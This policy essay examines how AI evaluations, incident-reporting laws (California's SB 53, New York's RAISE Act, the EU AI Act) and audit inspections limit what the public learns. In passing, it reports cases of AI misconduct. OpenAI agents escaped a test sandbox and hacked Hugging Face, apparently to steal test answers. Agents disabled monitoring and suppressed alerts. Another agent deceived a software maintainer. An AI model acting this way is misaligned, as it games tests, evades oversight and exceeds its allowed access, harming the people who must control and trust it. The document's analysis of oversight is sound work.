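Delay is useful when the details would make a fault easy to exploit or a company easy to recognise. The company may have repaired the fault or withdrawn the model by the time of publication, but customers will have used the model in the meantime without a warning. A publisher could agree with participants in advance to name any company that has not repaired the fault by a certain date. In the earlier example, the company would again face a loss of 100 unless it spent 40.

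To correct for silent exits, the publisher can report how many companies it invited and how many left. Readers of the report on 85 companies, which found serious problems at 18 per cent of them, would then know that another 15 had dropped out. The true rate for all 100 must lie between 15 per cent, if none of those 15 had a serious problem, and 30 per cent, if all of them did. In a small industry, the count can reveal a company's identity. If an evaluator says it invited five frontier developers and names the four that stayed, most readers can probably guess the fifth.

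## Can an audit finding be trusted when the company has removed the evidence?

On 5 November 2026, METR published a report on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Readers knew which company the report concerned, but they could not see most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic had removed it. The project was an evaluation, not an audit, but readers of a redacted audit would face the same problem.

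### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's staff worked on the assessment for about 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to METR's list, which Zvi quotes from the report, the material they received included benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, within a scope fixed beforehand that excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a small number of cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information even from METR.

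Two Anthropic researchers met METR's team frequently, collected data and did some of the analysis. METR believes the two know more than anyone else at the company about measuring this kind of acceleration. Their help probably saved METR from misreading unfamiliar records. But they worked for the company under assessment, and METR might not have noticed if they had left something out of the evidence they gathered.

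In return for this access, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could describe its access, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. According to uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report's opening, METR could also publish its overall conclusions about risk. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic decided what evidence to remove.

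METR could not repeat the reassuring statement about redactions from its May report on four companies, and instead told readers that important evidence was missing. It added a table of the key evidence it could and could not discuss, and says that the table and other notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Some of the descriptions are vague because clearer ones would have revealed what METR had agreed to hide.

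### Which conclusions a reader can check

Some of METR's conclusions depend more heavily on hidden evidence than others.

| METR's conclusion | What the public can see | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast | The growth of a benchmark index | More detailed estimates of the acceleration |
| AI is the main cause | Summaries of interviews and surveys, and a finding that training compute was not the cause | Much of the evidence on other causes |
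| No major bottleneck is likely to stop progress within 12 months | The conclusion and METR's doubts about it | The analysis of the possible bottlenecks |

For the first conclusion, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR allows for more error than this interval and would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The index concentrates on tasks with answers that a tester can verify, so it may overstate progress on other work.

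Readers can examine the index, but they cannot test all the models behind it. Zvi argues that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump, at Mythos, and no lasting change in the rate of progress, but that the unreleased models' scores rule this out. METR calls three of those models Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and understands that Anthropic uses other codenames internally. If Anthropic released the models, outsiders could run their own tests, but they would need to know which was which to compare the results with METR's.

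The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish. Employees using the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. Anthropic's overall progress had only doubled, so either the employees overestimated how much AI helped them or much of the company's progress depends on something other than their individual output. METR warned that these reports were hard to interpret. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but was much less certain that AI caused most of the acceleration.

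Readers have the least evidence about bottlenecks because Anthropic redacted that analysis. METR changed its view of them several times as it received more detailed information, and readers cannot tell what prompted those changes or whether another document might have prompted one more. METR's most worrying prediction, that progress could accelerate further, depends on its conclusion about bottlenecks and is therefore among the hardest to check.

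Zvi infers that METR has a stronger case than it was allowed to publish, but METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also reports some disagreement within METR's team. But METR's researchers had not expected a large acceleration, so they were not simply confirming what they already believed.

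### Anthropic's defence

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, defended the redactions on the day of publication. In his statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepts that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argues that an exact account of what is driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". If other developers followed it, he says, the risks that concern METR would get worse.

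The roadmap argument is a stronger reason to withhold methods than to withhold results. A competitor could copy a new training technique, but would gain much less from learning that Anthropic's progress had doubled, which METR published anyway. However, competitors could use a breakdown of which research produced the largest gains to decide where to spend their money, even if it described no techniques. Outsiders cannot judge how much of the removed evidence consisted of results that would help competitors.

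Neither of McCandlish's reasons justifies withholding the full report from a regulator or second evaluator who is bound to secrecy. METR says the public currently has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

The missing evidence is also relevant to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage risks as its models become more capable. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against the policy. Readers could then compare two accounts of the acceleration, although both would draw on Anthropic's data.

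### What a reviewer can correct

On 5 November, METR published a second document, a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic issues these reports periodically to explain the dangers of its models and how it manages them. METR compared the public version with a private one and with other non-public data. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to ETV Bharat.

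An outsider would have had trouble discovering this. Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had praised the company for disclosing alarming facts it could have withheld. The August report moderately reassured him, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". METR could test that presumption for the section on automated research and correct the public account without publishing the private evidence. But the correction came more than two months after the report. It also doesn't show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, since a company can also misjudge its own rate of progress.

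In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed no significant risk of sabotage, meaning actions by the models that could contribute to a later catastrophe. METR read drafts with and without the redactions, obtained more evidence in writing and in conversation, and agreed with Anthropic's assessment. It also commented on what Anthropic had chosen to redact, which gave readers an opinion on the missing passages from a reviewer that had read them.

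Anthropic and METR both revised their documents several times during this process, so METR may have corrected mistakes before the public could see them. But METR was reviewing Anthropic's argument rather than building its own. A reviewer can find a weak step in a company's argument and still miss a danger that the company never raised.

METR (2026) did a similar review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. It received a version that included five passages Anthropic had redacted from the public one, and Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions.

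Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on. Yet METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration. Anthropic did not need to redact this evidence because it had left it out of the report. METR did not review whether that omission was appropriate. A company that writes its own report can therefore withhold much of its evidence and still truthfully say that it redacted nothing.

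METR (2026) found in its original May review that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research, but METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence. It then published an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make, and promised another if the final wording affected its opinions. A reader who checked only whether METR agreed with Anthropic would have missed the criticism of Anthropic's reasoning.

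### OpenAI's edits and its terms for testers

Companies can influence an outside report without removing anything from it. According to РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters article on how METR and Redwood Research's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face attack took shape, OpenAI removed non-public data from the report and also changed its structure, tone and emphasis. The researchers said their main conclusions had not changed.

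Readers can allow for a redaction more easily than for a change of emphasis. If a company removes a number, the evaluator can state that it is missing. But if a serious finding moves from the summary to page 40, or an evaluator agrees to call a failure "notable" instead of "severe", the report may still contain all the facts, and there would be no redaction to disclose. Protecting trade secrets is a reason to remove data, but not to change the tone. However, a company may fairly object to a draft that exaggerates, and its comments can make a report more accurate.

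The researchers' assurance about their conclusions deserves some trust, because they had seen the evidence and put their names to the report. But they also admitted that, when editing, they considered whether other developers would invite them in, which makes the assurance less credible. According to the Ukrainian summary, more than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for fully independent reviews, broad access to models and protection for evaluators against retaliation by the companies.

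OpenAI's stated terms give evaluators more freedom than those edits might suggest. In September it said that AI companies and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing, and disclose methods and conflicts of interest. It also said that assessors should control their findings, while companies protect sensitive information. It later told Reuters that it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. AI companies already use contracts that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, and Reuters saw one of this kind.

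Whether a finding can be trusted depends largely on who decides what is confidential and which redactions are major. An evaluator that can disclose only that major redactions exist can tell readers less than METR could in November, when it could add that its conclusions depended on them. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is less restrictive because it lets Apollo explain how missing confirmation limits its conclusions.

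OpenAI also reviewed METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 before publication. Sato of METR defended this as reasonable for a public document that METR did not intend as formal oversight. His defence would not apply to an assessment that investors or governments use as a substitute for regulation.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised editorial independence in September as part of a proposal to embed outside evaluators in AI companies and give them access similar to an employee's. In the negotiations that followed, Anthropic and OpenAI feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators at work, and another was to bar evaluators from working at two companies at once.

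Both measures could make an evaluation less useful. Staff may speak less candidly if a colleague is listening, and an evaluator who sees only one company cannot tell whether its practices are unusual. In its own proposals, published on 14 October, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about both redactions and limits on access.

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. The six METR employees it covers received company hardware and office space. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch article, reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with these employees as they would with colleagues working on alignment. The agreement allows Anthropic to make only narrowly defined redactions, but its right to redact the November report had no such limits.

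The November investigation began before this agreement, and McCandlish describes it as separate, so its heavy redactions do not show that Anthropic broke the new terms. The restricted categories in the press reports are customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Headcounts and staff surveys, for example, do not obviously belong in any of them. If Anthropic keeps to narrow categories, METR's first report under the agreement should contain much more of this kind of evidence, so comparing it with the November redactions offers a way to test the new terms.

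Reuters lists these categories as information that METR's staff cannot see, but UA.News lists them as information that Anthropic can ask METR to remove. METR can tell readers how much the missing information matters only if it has seen it.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station inspectors permanently at the largest banks. But banks do not choose their inspectors, who act for a public authority with legal powers, while Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators. Anthropic sets conditions for independence, for example that evaluators must not own its shares or receive its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. These rules reduce the financial pressure on evaluators, but Anthropic still decides whom to invite.

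Other evaluators may not get the same terms as METR. Those in the middle of Anthropic's three tiers will receive less information but can publish without approval and publicly challenge redactions. Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides build a working relationship. In September it named Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, before the two had agreed on what Faculty could see or how it would report. Readers who know only that a company has an embedded evaluator therefore cannot tell whether that evaluator could publish an unwelcome finding.

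### How to judge a redacted finding

A reader should first check which records the evaluator saw. An evaluator that worked only from a company's summaries may honestly repeat the company's mistakes, so a good report states which records the evaluator examined, who selected them and what the company refused to provide.

How far a finding can be trusted also depends on whether the company could block the report or rewrite its conclusions. If it could, a reassuring conclusion is weak evidence, because the company would have approved it whether or not it was true. An alarming conclusion that the company allowed through is stronger evidence. Anthropic had no such power over METR's conclusions in November, though it controlled most of the evidence for them.

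A redaction statement is most useful when it covers each conclusion separately. A reader of the November report might reasonably accept that Anthropic's benchmark scores are rising faster but remain unsure whether there is a bottleneck ahead. A single sentence about whether the redactions mattered would not help the reader judge the two conclusions separately. The statement should also cover evidence that never entered the draft, or it will miss omissions like those in Anthropic's February report.

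Even a complete statement comes from the evaluator whose judgement is in question, so it helps if someone else has read the full text. Suppose the hidden evidence points to one of two conclusions that seem equally likely beforehand, and a competent evaluator picks the right one 70 per cent of the time. A reader who hears from one evaluator can be 70 per cent confident. If a second, equally competent evaluator reads the evidence without knowing the first one's answer, both will be right 49 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both will be wrong 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3). When they agree, they are therefore right about 84 per cent of the time (49/58).

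The gain from a second evaluator depends on the two evaluators making different mistakes. If the company withheld a crucial document from both, they would probably be wrong together, and their agreement would add little support for the finding. The second evaluator should therefore be able to request new evidence as well as read the first one's report.

McCandlish has said that many of METR's conclusions match his own. He is well placed to know, but he speaks for Anthropic, and his interests are mixed. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, and a finding of rapid progress could attract investors as well as alarm regulators. Another outside evaluator could read METR's full report under the same confidentiality rules and publish only whether it agreed with each conclusion, which would reveal very little to competitors. Zvi favours a more forceful option, first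 suggested by the journalist Kelsey Piper, in which the US Congress would subpoena Anthropic so that legislators could read the full report without the company's consent.

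## Which AI incidents must be reported to governments, and what will the public see?

METR could examine Anthropic only because the company agreed, but incident reporting laws apply without a company's consent. Since January 2026, California has required frontier developers to report certain incidents to the state. New York has passed a similar law, and the European Union has its own rules. Under these laws, a regulator normally learns which company had the incident, but the public may learn only that it happened somewhere in the industry.

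### One report under California's SB 53

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. Suppose a developer loses control of an AI agent on 1 March 2027, and the agent interferes with a hospital's equipment and injures a patient. The developer discovers this the same day.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives the developer 15 days from the discovery to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, so its report is due by 16 March. If the developer finds that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must also warn a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A developer that has alerted the police must still report to the Office within the 15 days, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for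 legislators.

The report can be brief. The Office's form must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer may amend its report if it learns more, but SB 53 does not require the developer to explain the cause or describe any repairs.

The Office must review every report from a developer. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the Office need not review those reports. The Office or the state's Attorney General may pass a report on to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or an appropriate state agency. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's own cybersecurity. A legislator could therefore receive a report with the company's name on it, but has no right under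 SB 53 to demand one. SB 53 does not include customers or rival developers among the permitted recipients.

SB 53 exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act, so journalists cannot get them through a public records request. The exemption also covers employees' reports of serious dangers and the summaries that large developers send the Office of Emergency Services, usually every three months, about catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI.

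The public will have to rely on an annual report. From 1 January 2027, the Office must give the Legislature and the governor "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed since the previous report. According to the committee's analysis, these reports are public summaries that will not reveal which developer was involved in an incident. The hospital incident would appear in the report due in January 2028, more than nine months after the Office heard about it.

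No annual report exists yet. A 7 August 2026 copy of the state's register of required reports lists none as filed under the entry *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The state does not appear to have released an interim count either, so outsiders cannot tell how many incident reports the Office has received, if any.

A large developer (one with annual revenue of more than $500 million) that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty in court. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

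### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 requires reports only of "critical safety incidents", and three of the four kinds involve actual harm. The hospital incident qualifies because somebody was hurt.

| Kind of incident | Is actual harm necessary? | Does the Hugging Face break-in qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them | Yes, death or bodily injury | No, nobody reported an injury |
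| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Yes | No, the losses were far too small |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model | Yes, death or bodily injury | No, nobody reported an injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | No, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision.

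The first category does not require a developer to report the theft of a frontier model's weights unless somebody was injured. SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers defines safety incidents more broadly, to include thefts that cause only a loss of property. But the chapter uses that definition to decide which employees count as responsible for safety incidents, and it does not require the company to report anything.

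Legislators deliberately narrowed the categories. The committee lists this change among several late amendments meant to satisfy the bill's opponents. Others cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed independent audits.

### Was the Hugging Face break-in reportable?

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary for the legal research organisation Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that the law can fail to cover the kind of event it should. They examine the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and the agents escaped from their isolated test environment and broke in, apparently to get the answers to the test.

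Since nobody was injured and the financial harm was limited, only the deception category could apply. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which might count as deceiving the company. But they might instead have been using every available means to finish the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

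SB 53 excludes deception that occurs during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". The exclusion probably does not apply here, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skills in a closed environment and apparently did not expect an attack on a real company.

The hardest condition to meet is that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. A regulator could point out that the agents carried out a cyberattack without human supervision and evaded their developer's control, both of which SB 53 associates with catastrophes. But Arnold and Llerena think the break-in was far from an event that could injure 50 people or cost $1 billion. Most improvements in AI somewhat increase the potential for harm, so evidence of greater hacking ability may not be enough. They conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. Californian officials also said the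 break-in fell below the threshold.

The near miss during AISI's July test seems even less likely to qualify, because SB 53 covers deception of the model's developer, and the Mythos 5 agent deceived a software maintainer.

A later disclosure by OpenAI fits the wording better because the agents involved had interfered with their own developer's controls. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the company reported in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Whether OpenAI had to report this would still depend on whether the agents had used deception and how much the risk of a catastrophe had risen.

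Arnold and Llerena mainly object that a company may need to investigate before it can answer such questions. Reports are meant partly to help officials judge how dangerous an event was, but under the deception category a company must report an event only if it has already shown a greater danger. The company is also the first to judge whether an incident qualifies, and if it decides that one doesn't, the Office may never hear about it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law by staying silent can report this to the authorities with legal protection.

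The proposed changes would require companies to report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced biological or cyber capabilities, or show that a safety measure failed. Loss of control and model theft would count even if they caused no harm. Companies would have to file many more reports. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations had already objected to the narrower law, saying that a company might not have all the facts within 15 days and could face a $1 million penalty for a paperwork error. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a company dealing with an emergency could send a simple notice first and a full report later.

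California may soon widen its incident-reporting duty. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, would widen incident reporting, cut the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. None of the recommendations the article lists would open incident reports to the public. The recommendations would need new legislation, which legislators can begin introducing when they return on 7 December.

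### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 gave companies 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would rewrite much of it to match California's wording, CalMatters reported. According to her announcement, companies will still have 72 hours to report, and an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services will issue annual reports.

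New York's deadline is much shorter than California's, but according to Arnold and Llerena, it defines a critical safety incident the same way. So does an Illinois law. If the Hugging Face break-in was not reportable in California, it would not have been reportable under the New York or Illinois definition either.

The EU's AI Act applies a different test. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". They must also inform national authorities where appropriate. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

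- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act does not require $1 billion in damage, so it covers many incidents that California's law would not. But its definition also requires actual harm, so a near miss would not normally qualify. OpenAI notified the EU's authorities of the Hugging Face break-in, though this does not prove that it had to.

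A voluntary Code of Practice gives companies a more detailed way to comply. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that reviews AI companies' safety practices, companies that sign the Code must send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on how severe the incident is. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must describe the chain of events, the harm, the people affected and the model's role, and analyse the root cause. An EU official should therefore learn a good deal more than a Californian official who receives only the minimum.

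Article 78 of the AI Act requires the authorities to protect the information they receive, including trade secrets, confidential business information and information that affects public security. Its list of protected interests does not include a company's name itself, but Article 55 does not require the AI Office to publish the name, so a report that names the company can stay out of public view. Article 78 also lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators in countries that have agreed to keep it secret. Arnold and Llerena think such an agreement could give US officials useful warnings.

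The table compares the reporting duties, including California's proposed changes.

| Rules | What a company must report | Deadline | Recipient | Does the regulator know the name? | Does the public learn it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Yes | Not from the annual report |
| California, imminent danger | Critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority | Yes | SB 53 does not require it |
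| California, recommendations of November 2026 | A wider range of incidents | 48 hours for critical safety incidents | Government agencies | Yes | No change in the recommendations CalMatters lists |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, defined as in California | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Yes | No automatic publication |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious incidents | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes | No automatic publication |

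### Federal proposals

The United States has no equivalent federal duty for frontier developers. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed an AI Agent Accountability Act. It had not become law by 18 November 2026, when Newsom cited the lack of federal AI rules to justify California's recommendations. In September, CalMatters judged that federal regulation was unlikely because President Trump wanted to speed up AI development.

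Where no law applies, the public depends on what companies choose to disclose. A Stanford University group that tracks openness in the industry found that only 3 of 13 companies regularly published incident reports, according to CalMatters. The Future of Life Institute's review in late 2025 found no public information about a framework at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI for reporting serious incidents.

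A federal law could also reduce what California learns about AI incidents. SB 53 allows the state's Office of Emergency Services to designate federal rules that are at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A company could then meet its state reporting duty by following the federal rules, even if they did not require it to report to California. The state's annual summary could leave out incidents reported only to the federal government, unless federal officials passed the reports on.

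### Why California keeps the reports confidential

California's constitution requires legislators to justify any new law that limits public access to official records. In SB 53, they explained that incident reports might contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". For example, a report might describe how an agent escaped from a test environment, and somebody could use the description to exploit the same weakness at other companies before they fixed it.

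This is a good reason to withhold technical details until companies have fixed the problem, but a weaker reason to withhold the company's name, which the state could publish afterward.

The committee hoped that sharing reports within government would encourage cooperation with the industry and reduce the gap between what companies and regulators know. The business groups wanted stronger protection. They warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal reports from the Office, and argued that companies should not have to disclose trade secrets at all.

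SB 53 lets developers redact the safety frameworks and model reports they must publish, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years. These explanations resemble METR's redaction statement, except that the company writes them. The anonymised annual summary gives readers no comparable way to check what the Office left out.

Before the law took effect, CalMatters pointed out that the summary might help the public understand how capable AI models are of attacking infrastructure or acting without human direction, but would not show which models pose the threat. The injured patient in the earlier example might read that the Office had reviewed three cases in which developers lost control of their models, but she could not tell from the summary whether hers was one of them or which company's agent had injured her.

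Anonymity may not protect the companies well either. In January 2026, LawAI knew of only two that had publicly reached SB 53's computing threshold, OpenAI and xAI. More may have reached it since, but an unnamed company can be easy to identify in such a small group.

Arnold and Llerena accept the need for confidentiality but want governments to be able to inform the public where appropriate. They note that academics, bloggers and employees of rival companies quickly raised useful questions about the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI and Hugging Face had both disclosed it. Outsiders could have learned very little from an anonymised total. However, Arnold and Llerena also suggest that laws could let companies anonymise and aggregate some of their reports, so that companies that look for problems are not punished for finding them. Depending on how this worked, the regulator might not know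 the companies' names either.

### What the regulator can do with a name

Under SB 53, a company has to explain an incident to the Office of Emergency Services, which can identify the company and review what it did. This meets part of Bovens's definition of accountability, but towards the regulator rather than the public.

But knowing the name does not give the Office much power. LawAI found that the Office has no clear authority to make companies change their behaviour, and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless somebody has broken the law. SB 53 penalises large developers for failing to report, making misleading statements about their safety practices or breaking their own published frameworks, but not for the incident itself. In the hospital example, the developer could report on the fifteenth day and face no penalty under SB 53 if it had been truthful and had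 followed its framework. The patient might still have a claim under other laws if she found out whom to sue.

Other laws can also let officials question a company and make the answers public. On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. His office had sent the company an investigative subpoena at the end of September. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports Bonta's claim that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If both figures count the same kind of event, OpenAI had publicly disclosed about a third of the incidents it acknowledged to the state.

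The higher figure came from an investigation, and the public learned of it because Bonta included it in a complaint that named OpenAI. He is asking the court to order the company to change its conduct and give up any profits from the alleged violations. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

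## What do audit rules make public, and what keeps auditors truthful?

In the United States, outside auditors check the accounts of companies that sell shares to the public, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) checks the auditors. Congress created the PCAOB through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other large companies. The PCAOB must publish a report on every inspection of a firm that audits public companies. However, the Act requires it to keep some of its criticisms secret for at least a year, and it never publishes them if the firm fixes the problems in time.

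### What the PCAOB publishes

The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026) is typical of its reports on the largest firms. Inspectors reviewed parts of 64 audits by PwC. In six of them, they found that PwC had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion on the client's accounts or financial controls. The inspectors chose most of the 64 because the audits looked risky, so six in 64 is not an estimate of how often PwC's audits fall short.

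The PCAOB names PwC but identifies each client only by a letter and an industry. "Issuer A", for example, is an industrial company that had wrongly classified some convertible debt (debt that can be exchanged for shares) as a long-term liability. According to the report, this was PwC's first audit of the company, which later corrected its accounts. Companies normally announce such corrections, so a determined investor could probably identify Issuer A. A client that had corrected nothing would be much harder to identify.

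The PCAOB has a good reason to leave out clients' names. It is inspecting the auditor, and a weak audit does not prove that the client's accounts are wrong. The inspectors see the auditor's records and the client's public statements, but have no direct access to the client's books. If they named the client, investors might sell shares in a company that had done nothing wrong.

The PCAOB's practice of naming the auditor but not its client is a poor precedent for leaving out the name of an AI developer. An evaluator such as METR corresponds to PwC, and a developer such as Anthropic corresponds to PwC's client. A regulator that copied the PCAOB would name METR if its work fell short and call Anthropic "Developer A". That wouldn't settle whether METR should name Anthropic in its own reports. In finance, the auditor's opinion on a public company's accounts names the company.

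PwC also told the inspectors about 132 possible breaches of auditor independence rules, involving 71 clients. Most concerned financial relationships, such as investments in companies the firm audited. The PCAOB warns against comparing firms by these totals, because a firm that monitors its staff closely may report more breaches. METR's collection of AI incidents has the same weakness, since a company that monitors its AI systems closely may report more incidents.

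### Criticisms that stay secret if the firm fixes them

The second part of an inspection report covers a firm's quality control, meaning the systems it uses to make sure its staff do audits properly. The PCAOB gives any criticisms of these systems to the firm but leaves them out of the public version. The firm then has 12 months to address them.

According to the PCAOB's *Additional Insights on the Remediation Process* (2023), the firm then submits evidence of what it has changed. The PCAOB's staff consider whether the change is new, addresses the criticism, is well designed, has taken effect and works. They recommend a decision to the Board, which decides on each criticism separately. If the Board is not satisfied, the firm has 30 days to ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, to review the decision. The PCAOB publishes the criticism unless the SEC overturns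 the decision.

The Board looks for good faith and "reasonable progress", so a firm can satisfy it without completely solving the problem. The Board's staff may accept a longer plan if the firm could not have finished within a year, but they expect more from a firm that has received the same criticism before.

The PwC report is dated 12 June 2026, so PwC has until 12 June 2027 to address any criticisms in the secret part, though the public does not know whether there are any. If nothing has appeared by 2028, PwC may have had no criticisms to address, may have addressed them, or may still be waiting for a decision. The PCAOB does publish criticisms when it is not satisfied with the response. On 1 September 2026, it released additional portions of two older reports because the problems had not been fixed to its satisfaction (PCAOB, 2026).

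This is a working example of the repair deadline suggested earlier for unnamed findings. Until the deadline passes, the firm's clients and their investors may be relying on a faulty system.

### What conditional secrecy has achieved

The secret criticisms contain information that investors could use. *The Economic Consequences of Audit Firms' Quality Control System Deficiencies* uses an unusual set of PCAOB data on these criticisms. It finds that firms with more deficiencies tended to do lower-quality audits, and that leaving them unrepaired lowered audit quality further.

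The deadline seems to have some effect even before the PCAOB publishes anything. Johnson, Reichelt and Soileau (2018), in *No news is bad news*, studied the firms that the PCAOB inspects every year, using data from 2007 to 2015. After the first date on which the criticisms could have become public, the firms' audit fees fell, which the researchers interpret as a loss of reputation, and the quality of their clients' financial reporting improved. The PCAOB did not publish the criticisms until one to four years later than expected. However, it had become tougher with audit firms around the start of the study period, so the threat of publication may not explain the whole improvement.

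Buslepp, DeLisle and Victoravich (2018), in *Does Part II of the PCAOB inspection report provide new information*, measured whether criticised firms lost market share. They found no sign that clients reacted when the PCAOB published the secret part of the report, but the firms had lost market share before then. Firms criticised for their audit work lost it after the first part came out, and firms criticised for their management lost it between the end of the 12 months and publication of the secret part. The researchers conclude that clients seem to learn of the criticisms before they are published.

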